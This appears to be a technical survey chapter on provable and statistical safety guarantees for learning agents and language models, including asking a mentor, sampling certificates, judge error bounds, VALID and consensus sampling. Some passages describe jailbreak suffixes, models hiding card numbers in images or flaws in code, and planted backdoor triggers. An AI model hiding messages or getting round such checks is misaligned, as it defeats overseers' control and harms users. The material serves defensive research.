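Some tasks have no simple safe controller, so the system has to ask a person. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can either act on each input or ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the overall chance is the product of these chances over all rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, because trying an action to see what happens could be catastrophic.

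The agent can reuse an answer only if similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

For example, suppose L is 0.02 and the mentor's treatment for a patient is 99.9% safe. The treatment the mentor chose for another patient at distance 0.1 is then at least 99.7% safe for the first patient.

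This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 100%, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action never has more than a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe in any one round. But an agent that asks 100 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about four in a million.

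### When to act and when to ask

In that proof, the mentor's choices follow no pattern. If the mentor's policy instead belongs to a known class of limited complexity, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question can fall towards zero as the number of rounds grows. It is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension, with inputs that aren't too concentrated on a few values, or a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

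Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, achieve this with the following algorithm:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action. It learns from questions that the agent asks at random times.
2. The agent looks through its stored cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took the same action.
3. If that case is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the case.
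4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The learning method limits how many proposals are wrong, and the threshold ε limits the harm from each. If the agent takes a wrong action without asking, the mentor took the same action in a case at most ε away, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops by at most Lε. Halving ε halves this maximum drop but requires more questions, because with n input variables, covering the space takes about 2ⁿ times as many cases. That is 4 times as many for two variables and 1,024 times as many for ten.

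For T rounds, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The upper bounds on the regret and on the share of rounds in which the system asks a question then both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table applies this rate to a million rounds, leaving out constants and the complexity of the policy class.

| Inputs, n | Threshold, ε | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
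| 2 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% |

With ten inputs, reducing the share to 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ rounds. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of existing examples, instead of no knowledge, could improve this considerably.

The 2025 paper also covers environments where an action can permanently change what comes next. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the agent wrecks a car in the first minute, the reward it loses afterwards therefore counts against it. Even by this measure, the agent's average shortfall per round falls towards zero.

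The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it needs exact distances between inputs, which Plaut and colleagues liken to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs. The distances also have to reflect risk. If a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray is much more dangerous than a 3-millimetre one, the encoding has to put the two far apart, which requires someone to know about the difference in danger in advance.

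### Imitating an expert until the evidence runs out

*Learning When to Stop* replaces the distance threshold with disagreement between policies. The learner gets an expert's recorded actions from a training environment, but only the situations the expert passed through in the new environment, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands. It keeps every policy that matches all the recorded actions, follows one, and chooses a small group of the others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the policy it is following.

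As in PQ learning, the theorem bounds both needless stops in the training environment and the loss from errors made before stopping in the new environment. With n recordings from each environment, and policies that always act the same way in the same situation, both bounds shrink roughly as 1/√n. The bound on loss is expressed as a fraction of the largest possible total loss, and it doesn't weaken as tasks get longer if all the policies use the same rule at every step.

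In the experiments, an expert took over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much the expert's help narrowed the gap between pure imitation and the expert. The learner had only 30 demonstrations, and the method was an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Training episodes with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
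| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

On every task except the pendulum, simpler rules for combining the policies did about as well. The method also failed when situations resembled the training data, as the walking robot's later positions did after a single shove at the start. It closed none of the gap in that test. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over control late was worse than never handing it over.

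### How fallbacks fail

Some systems have no safe way to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can't halt in mid-air, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace, which is safe only until the fuel runs low. Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate systems handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary.

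A person may react too slowly. If a driver needs three seconds to take over, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres before the driver brakes. The monitor can allow for this delay only if it has a known maximum, which an inattentive driver's delay does not. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the main controller and the automatic system was the fallback, which is safer when there are only seconds to act.

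A person may also give the wrong answer. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does almost as well as its mentor, so if the mentor has only a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent's chance may also be only about 90%. They suggest that if no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use the system for that task.

False alarms can lead people to switch the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a collision, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled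 up. The system also offers no protection during landings and refuelling, when it stays inactive.

Rejections also tend to happen at the same time. Suppose a company runs 200 driverless cars, each of which needs remote help 0.5% of the time, and employs five operators. If the cars need help independently, more than five need it at once only about 0.06% of the time. But a snowstorm could make all 200 cars reject their camera images within minutes, while hardly changing how often they need help over the year. A limit on the total number of questions, like Plaut and colleagues', doesn't prevent many from arriving at once. Each car may be able to stop safely without an operator, but 200 stopped cars can block ambulances.

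## Language models: what breaks, and what sampling can certify

Most of the methods so far were designed for inputs such as measurements or images. A large language model receives text, called the prompt, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore get different responses. Almost every earlier method depends on something that prompts don't have.

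### Too many prompts, and nearly all of them new

There are too many possible prompts to check one by one, although their number is finite, like the number of rounded inputs in Jia and Rinard's method. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had checked a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁰. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain.

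An envelope around the training data doesn't help either. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10 trillion different 100-token sequences, so nearly every prompt of that length is new. A system that rejected new prompts would reject almost everything, including ordinary questions that the model answers well. It could instead reject only improbable text, but then it would reject a patient's misspelled question and might accept a well-written request for help with a crime.

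The nearest-example test, Lipschitz interpolation and Plaut and colleagues' rule for when to ask a mentor all need a distance under which nearby inputs call for similar outputs. There is no accepted distance like this for prompts. "Can I take 4 of these tablets?" and "Can I take 40 of these tablets?" differ by one character but may need opposite answers. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" share only the word "a", yet the chatbot should answer both by disclosing that it is a machine. If the distance counts changed characters, the Lipschitz constant has to be so large that the bound allows almost any answer to any new prompt.

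Rejectron works without a distance measure between inputs, but it requires a class of rules small enough that the training labels determine most of the remaining answers. Nobody has such a class for choosing the right response to a prompt.

### No formula for "harmless"

"Harmless" and "correct", like "contains a pedestrian", have no formula that a verifier could check, so researchers use a substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, a second model that judges the responses, or human reviewers.

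One test in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt asking for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and counts a response as harmful if it names any of three listed tools. Any guarantee from this test therefore covers only whether responses name those tools. One of them is Scapy, a general networking package, so a response that refused to help and warned against misusing Scapy would count as harmful. Working instructions based on a tool not on the list would count as harmless.

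Size is a further obstacle, since many language models have billions of parameters, far more than VGG-16.

### Proofs about boxes of numbers

One way around the size problem is to verify a small classifier that screens messages before they reach the language model. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, developed a method for this, which they later used to create the competition's safeNLP benchmark. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another recognises medical questions. A chatbot could send both kinds to a tightly controlled system with prepared answers. The method works as follows:

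1. Take a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generate variants with typos, missing words or a different word order. A language model called Vicuna adds paraphrases.
2. Use another model to turn each variant into an embedding, which here is a list of 30 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings are supposed to get similar numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains all the variants.
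4. Have a verifier try to prove that the classifier, which has 128 hidden ReLUs, gives the right label at every point in the box.

The 2026 competition used 1,080 of these boxes and allowed 20 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all of them, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. The benchmark is therefore practically solved as a test for verifiers.

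The implications for sentences are much less clear. Most points in the space don't represent any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. A proved box may contain no sentence except the one it was built around. A counterexample may also be a point that no text can produce, in which case the classifier could be right about every sentence in a box that failed.

The results depend heavily on the size of the boxes. The table shows results for an ordinary classifier and 3,400 questions about whether the chatbot is a machine. The last column gives the share of 144,500 reworded questions that fell inside at least one box, whether or not the box was proved.

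| Boxes | Typical volume | Boxes proved | Reworded questions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 wide in every direction | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| 0.1 wide in every direction | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38.47% |
| Drawn around variants with changed words | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One box for all the questions | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0% | 50.91% |

Choosing boxes only by the share proved would favor the smallest ones, which contain almost no new questions. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The table's proofs come from ERAN, a verifier that can fail to prove true properties. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the boxes in the third row, and 45.12% after the classifier had been trained on those boxes.

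In a later test, the proved boxes of the best classifiers contained 21.65% of the reworded questions about machines and 70.6% of the reworded medical questions. Rewordings outside the boxes had no guarantee. The boxes would probably contain a smaller share of real users' rewordings, because the rewordings in this test came from the same methods used to build the boxes.

A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Vicuna reworded one user's question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the box includes that sentence, the verifier proves that the classifier will give it the wrong label. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the dataset on chatbot identity. One judged that the original label no longer fitted 20% of them, and the other judged that it no longer fitted 24%. Across all the rewordings they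 checked, they often disagreed about which labels were still right.

Casadio and colleagues found few such errors in the finished boxes. At most three of the 3,400 boxes contained a sentence from the wrong class, and none of the 989 medical boxes did. But they searched only with variants of sentences already in the datasets. The consequences of an error depend on what the box is for. A stray sentence causes a little inconvenience if the box marks questions that need a prepared answer, but if the box marks safe requests, the sentence could be a dangerous request that the system has been proved to let through.

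A system could get the same guarantee without a classifier or verifier by checking whether a message's embedding lies in one of the boxes and, if so, assigning that box's label. The hard part is knowing which sentences each box contains, and a verifier can't help with that.

### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Sampling measures how often a model fails rather than whether it can fail. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a fixed source and runs the model once on each. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

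Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand prompts takes 3,000 prompts without a failure. One in a million takes 3 million, and one in a billion takes 3 billion, or almost a year of testing at 100 prompts a second.

When there are failures, testers often use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probability of each possible number of failures. Two failures in 100 prompts give a 95% interval from 0.24% to 7.0%. Because the interval limits the rate on both sides, its upper end with no failures is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than before.

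The calculation is easy, but someone has to define the source of the prompts and draw from it independently. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. A Lumos program describes possible prompts as a graph, picks random parts of the graph, and either inserts them into text templates or turns them into images using other software.

One program tests whether a model gives harmful replies when a user keeps asking for something harmful. It uses a graph in which each node is a harmful question and lines connect questions with related meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, which fails if any of the model's replies is harmful. Each whole conversation counts as one sample because the replies within it affect one another.

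The main results are certified minimum failure rates. In driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave a safe response at most 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when the prompts were designed to extract it. For the email test, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled prompts and used a verifier to bound the chance of a leak over all possible responses to each prompt.

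Bad results like these take few samples to detect, because a model that fails a quarter of the time will soon produce a failure. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for models in real use. However, some limits on a model's output hold for every prompt, as the next section explains.

### Errors by the judge

When there are millions of responses, another language model, known as a judge, usually labels which ones are failures. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, prove limits on how often a judge is wrong.

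One method is to adjust an existing safety judge, such as Llama Guard, using n labelled examples, and then measure its error on the same examples. The measured error is normally too low, because the adjustment was chosen to fit those examples. The correction depends on how many bits are needed to describe the adjustment. A short description allows relatively few possible judges, so it is unlikely that any of them has a measured error far below its true error.

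Let q be the measured error and p the true error. If p is above q, then with 95% probability over the draw of the examples,

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(20(2 + √(2n)))) / n,

where b is the length of the description in bits, plus a small overhead. An ordinary adjustment might consist of a million 16-bit numbers, which would make the bound useless with 10,000 examples. In the most compact version that Lamb and colleagues describe, the adjustment is one 2-bit number for each of Llama Guard's 32 layers. These take 64 bits, and a single scale that all the layers share takes another 16, for a total of 80. Storing a separate scale for each layer would take 576 bits.

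Suppose the judge gets 10% of 10,000 examples wrong. The bound on its true error is then about 14% with the 80-bit adjustment and 21% with the 576-bit one. A test on 10,000 fresh examples with the same result would give a bound of about 10.5%, but someone would have to label them. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, though it also loosens quickly as the number of examples falls. With 1,000 examples, the 80-bit bound is about 25%.

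Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four datasets with two measures of error. Sharing one scale gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations, and the size of the adjustment mattered more than the size of the judge.

A judge's errors also weaken every certificate that relies on it. If the judge finds no failures in n responses, the true failure rate can be as high as 3/n plus the judge's error rate. With a judge whose certified error is 14%, three million prompts without a reported failure show only that the model fails less than about 14% of the time. To support a claim of one in a million, the judge would have to overlook failures in fewer than one in a million responses, and confirming this would probably take millions of human labels.

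### Bounds for a single prompt

A single prompt also has a failure rate, because the model samples its words at random. Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit on this rate that is certain, whereas a limit estimated from samples holds only with a stated confidence.

Suppose a model's response to a prompt opens with three tokens that have probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. The model produces this opening 0.05% of the time. If the opening is already harmful, and nothing that follows can make it harmless, the failure rate for that prompt is at least 0.05%. Adding the probabilities of other harmful openings raises this lower bound. The total can't exceed the true rate even if some openings are missing, so a search for harmful openings can stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

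Harmful openings are hard to find among the enormous number of possible responses. Nazeri and colleagues compare the network's internal values on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then search first among openings that are probable and whose internal values resemble those of the harmful group. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful openings and the bound is lower but still valid.

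The table compares their lower bounds with the upper ends of Clopper–Pearson intervals from ordinary sampling. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens per test, which was enough for only about 10 to 70 sampled responses, none of them harmful.

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Lower bound | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | An explosive, for peaceful purposes | 3 in 100 trillion | 28.4% |
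| Llama 3.2 3B | An explosive, for a bomb | 4 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 4 in 100 million | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | 2 in 100 million | 11.9% |

Even in the second row, where the bounds are closest, the upper bound is over 100,000 times the lower. More sampling would narrow the gap, but the lower bound can only show that a model fails a safety requirement. A result above zero isn't surprising in itself, since language models give some probability to a huge range of responses. The method is probably most useful for finding harmful responses that developers can use to retrain the model.

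### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Ordinary sampling wastes information because it treats a prompt that nearly produced a harmful response the same as one that came nowhere near. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each prompt's chance of producing an unwanted behaviour and examine how the highest of these chances grows as they test more prompts.

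Suppose the worst prompt in a typical batch of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response. In a batch of 1,000, the worst prompt's chance is one in 100,000, and in a batch of 10,000 it is one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, a batch of 10 million will contain a prompt that produces a harmful response one time in ten. A test of 10,000 prompts would show this trend even if it produced no harmful responses.

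Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of unwanted behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. That could be very useful to a company that tests a model on thousands of prompts before millions of people use it.

However, Nazeri and colleagues point out that these estimates have no guarantee of accuracy. The pattern among the worst prompts seen so far doesn't have to continue. A rare phrase might make the model misbehave every time, while similar phrases have no effect. If that phrase appears in one prompt in a billion, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no sign of it. Ruling out such phrases requires an assumption about the model, much as limiting a function's slope between samples requires an assumption about the function.

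### When the prompts change

Each of these results holds only while certain conditions stay fixed. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt, so adding one word requires a new calculation. The sampling certificates and the bound for judges require the source of the prompts to stay the same. Lamb and colleagues also require the monitored model to keep the same weights, standing instructions and method of picking tokens. If a change to any of these alters the distribution of prompts and responses, the certificate must be recomputed.

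A small change in where prompts come from can greatly raise the limit on a model's failure rate. Suppose a tester has shown that a model fails on fewer than one in a million prompts. Then one prompt in a thousand starts coming from a new source, perhaps because users are sharing a trick that gets around the model's safety training. The model could fail on all of these new prompts, so the limit rises to about one in a thousand. Even if the original sample included hostile prompts, it only measured how the model handles those kinds of hostile prompts in those proportions.

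The source of inputs can also change without any new users. A language model that works as an agent reads web pages, runs programs and adds the results to its own prompt, so its earlier outputs influence its later inputs, as in the closed loop of a network controlling an aircraft. A certificate for single responses doesn't cover the situations that the agent's own actions lead to. Testers can sample whole tasks instead, as Chaudhary and colleagues do with conversations, but the certificate then holds only while the tasks, and the behavior of the websites and people involved, stay as they were in the test.

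## Guarantees on a language model's output that hold for every prompt

The limit on the clipped x² network's output held for every input, unlike a sampling certificate. Several designs similarly restrict a language model's output using something the prompt can't influence, such as a second model that never sees the prompt, a fixed grammar, or a plan the system settles on before it reads any untrusted text.

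### A guide model that never sees the prompt

A health service might run a chatbot that should answer only health questions. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider users who get such a chatbot to help with tax fraud by adding a string of odd characters to the request. Training the chatbot to refuse such requests doesn't guarantee that it will, because a new string may bypass the training. Their method, VALID, adds a small language model called the guide, which they train from scratch on permitted text only. The guide scores each answer without seeing the prompt.

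Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and let G(y) be the guide's probability for the same answer. N is the number of tokens in y, and k is a threshold that the engineer chooses. The system works as follows:

1. The main model generates an answer y.
2. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) is at most kN, the system releases the answer.
3. Otherwise it discards the answer and returns to step 1. After T failed tries, it declines to answer.

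With k = 2, an answer passes only if the main model gives each token, on average, at most four times the probability the guide gives it.

The guarantee takes a few lines to prove. On a single try, the main model generates y with probability L(y|x). If y fails the test, the chance of releasing it is zero. If y passes, rearranging the test gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y). Either way, one try releases y with probability at most 2^(kN)·G(y), and T tries release it with probability at most

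2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear in this expression, so the limit holds for every prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose k = 2 and T = 1, and a forbidden answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 2⁻⁶ (about 1.6%) under the guide. Then G(y) = 2⁻¹²⁰, and the limit is 2⁴⁰ · 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁴. For a permitted answer of the same length, the guide might give each token 2⁻¹·⁵, or about 35%. The limit is then 2¹⁰, and since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee doesn't restrict this answer.

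The test rejects the forbidden answer if an attacker's prompt makes the main model too likely to generate it. Suppose a prompt raises the main model's probability for the answer to 1/2 per token, which is 32 times the guide's probability. The test allows at most four times the guide's probability, so the system rejects the answer whenever the main model generates it. The system can output the answer only if the prompt makes the main model's probability for it 2⁻⁴ per token or less, and then the main model will almost never generate it.

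The threshold grows with N because the ratio does. In one of Emde and colleagues' examples, the main model gives every token 10%, while the guide gives 5% to tokens in permitted answers and 1% to tokens in forbidden ones. The log-ratio grows by 1 per token for permitted answers and by 3.3 for forbidden ones. A permitted answer of ten tokens scores 10, about the same as a forbidden answer of three, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups. A threshold of 2N separates them at every length, but the factor 2^(kN) in the guarantee also grows with length, which weakens the guarantee.

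The guide alone would be safer still, but it is usually a much worse model. On a toy task of sorting characters, a small model trained only on permitted examples produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### One forbidden answer, or any of them

The health service needs to know how likely the chatbot is to give any forbidden answer at all, and there are many ways to explain tax fraud. If each of the 20 positions in the example above could hold any of 32 tokens, there would be 32²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ forbidden answers. With a limit of 2⁻⁸⁰ on each, the limits add up to 2²⁰, or about a million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

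The chance of releasing some forbidden answer of N tokens is at most 2^(kN)·T times the total probability that the guide gives to all forbidden answers of that length. For k = 2, N = 20 and T = 1, the multiplier is about 1.1 trillion, so the bound guarantees a chance below one in a million only if the guide's total is below about 10⁻¹⁸. Adding up that total requires a complete list of forbidden answers. Confirming it by sampling is impractical, since the 3/n rule would require over 3 × 10¹⁸ answers from the guide, none of them forbidden.

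Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable. They instead collect a sample of answers on other topics and report the highest limit among them, ε. For example, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from the sample a year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so this ε is about right for any single answer. But if the sample contains 1,000 answers, the limits allow about 300 of them a year in total. Forbidden answers outside the sample may also have limits above ε.

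### The cost on medical questions

The main test used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. The guide learned from about 200,000 medical questions and answers in the PubMedQA dataset, and then from the main model's own answers to such questions. The sample of forbidden answers came from a general reading-comprehension dataset with the medical topics removed. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of medical answers, 95% of the non-medical answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰.

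The next table shows how tighter certificates affected the score on PubMedQA's test questions.

| Highest limit in the sample, ε | Score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the system would have released the reference answer. The scores therefore don't measure whether the model's own explanations are right.

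Results were much weaker on medical questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The score was 14.1% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and 37.1% even with ε = 1, which guarantees nothing about the worst answer in the sample. Emde and colleagues found that the guide gave many of the exam answers low probabilities because they differed from its training text. The guide is in effect a density check like Bishop's, applied to answers instead of inputs, and it too can reject good material that its training data didn't cover.

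Allowing five tries (T = 5) roughly halved the number of medical answers the system rejected at thresholds above 2. It also makes the limit on the probability of each forbidden answer five times higher, which matters little if the limit was 2⁻⁸⁰ to begin with.

Emde and colleagues also point out that the guide isn't given the question. A tax chatbot should be able to answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the system may then give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. Training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would reduce this problem. It would also make answers longer, which helps because the limits on short answers are weak. With k = 2 and a guide probability of 2⁻⁶ per token, the limit on a two-token answer's probability is as high as one in 256.

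The guide's scores also don't reliably reflect meaning. "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol" may get similar scores, so dangerous medical advice can pass. Emde and colleagues think the method can keep a model off a topic but probably can't make it give good answers on a permitted topic. An attacker can also prompt the main model to start its answer with a string that the guide scores highly. The theorem still holds, but the limit for that longer answer may be weaker.

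### Agreement among several models

Some outputs are dangerous for reasons unrelated to their topic. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider models that hide a message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program. Some hidden messages are provably undetectable from the image alone. But a model that hides a credit card number has to favour images that encode the number, so it gives the image it generates a much higher probability than a model that hides nothing would.

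Consensus sampling uses this difference. It takes m models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which:

1. Pick one of the m models at random and have it generate an answer y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the m models gives to y.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all m.
4. Otherwise return to step 1. After R rounds without a release, decline to answer.

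Suppose there are three models and s = 2. One model gives an unsafe answer a probability of 50%, and the other two give it one in a million. The answer comes up in about one round in six, and the system then releases it with a probability of six in a million. Each round therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it, the same as if the system sampled from only the other two models. If all three models give an answer the same probability, the system always releases it when it comes up.

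The proof follows the same steps. A round generates y with a probability equal to the average over all m models, which cancels the denominator in step 3. That leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't be larger than the average over the safe models. Adding this up over any set of unsafe answers, and over R rounds, gives

(chance of an unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average chance for the s safest models).

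This limit covers the whole set of unsafe answers without anyone having to define the set, which VALID's limit can't do in practice. It also restricts hidden messages to at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer on average. For R = 4 that is 2.3 bits, so leaking a 20-digit card number would take at least about 29 answers.

The inequality holds for every prompt, but its right-hand side depends on the prompt. If a prompt makes even the safest s models give unsafe answers 1% of the time, the limit for R = 4 is 4%. Some tricks work on models from many developers, and the guarantee gives little protection against them. Kalai and colleagues think the method may be more useful against backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than m − s of the models.

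### When the models disagree

Consensus sampling often declines to answer if the safe models rarely give substantial probability to the same answers. Z is the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give that answer. Each round releases an answer with probability Z, so the system declines after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R.

The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1. The system then declines at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and 0.5% with 50. But with 50 rounds, the guarantee limits the system's risk only to 50 times the safe models' average.

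Two models that agree on a yes-or-no question also overlap in their outputs. In a long answer, they may give the same advice in different words, so the overlap can shrink exponentially with the answer's length. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation for language models.

Their image test largely avoided it, because two of the three sources were the same image model used normally and so overlapped completely. The third source hid a card number in every image, so picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned such an image, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

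A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes a version that never declines. If all R rounds fail, it looks at the rejected answers that had the best chance of acceptance. It then releases the one with the highest total probability under the m − s models that favour it most. The limit on risk gains an extra term,

(1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this last step releases an unsafe answer. The paper calls the term negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. However, if Z is one in a million and R is 10, (1 − Z)^R is 0.99999, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on ρ, which has no proven limit. With R = 1, the system always releases its only candidate, exactly as if it had picked a model at random. The paper reports better safety than the original method in its experiments. The proof is weakest, though, when the models disagree, and that is when the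 original would have declined.

### Restricting the output to a grammar

Software that uses a language model's output often needs it in a fixed format, such as JSON, a standard notation for named fields and their values. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces the format. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest. Like ConstraintNet's last layer, this allows only permitted outputs, whatever the weights or the prompt. The guarantee is certain if the software is correct and the output is complete before it reaches its length limit. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes that commercial language model providers use such systems widely.

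A valid output can still be wrong, and the restriction can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a hospital's format requires a field called "tumour" to be "yes" or "no". For an unusual scan report, the unrestricted model might assign a probability of 96% to "unclear", 3% to "yes" and 1% to "no". After the program removes "unclear", the probabilities become 75% for "yes" and 25% for "no". Adding "unclear" to the allowed values would fix this, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

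In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without the restriction, 79% to 100% of outputs had the required format, depending on the model, and with it, all of them did. The content usually improved too. For example, prices that a model had written as text became numbers. But on a task that called for both a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, which the format allowed. Another model produced both, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

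Larger models also get the form right more often than the content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into a given format. Nearly all the outputs had the right format, but the best model got 83.0% of values exactly right for ordinary text, 67.2% for text from scanned documents and 23.7% for meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict and counted "United States" instead of "American" as an error, as well as a correct value in the wrong position in a list.

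The restriction can also make a model less accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for JSON in the prompt without enforcing it had a much smaller effect. Training can recover some of the loss. *GrammarRL* (2026) trained models to work within their grammars and improved results by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks when the model always took the most probable allowed token.

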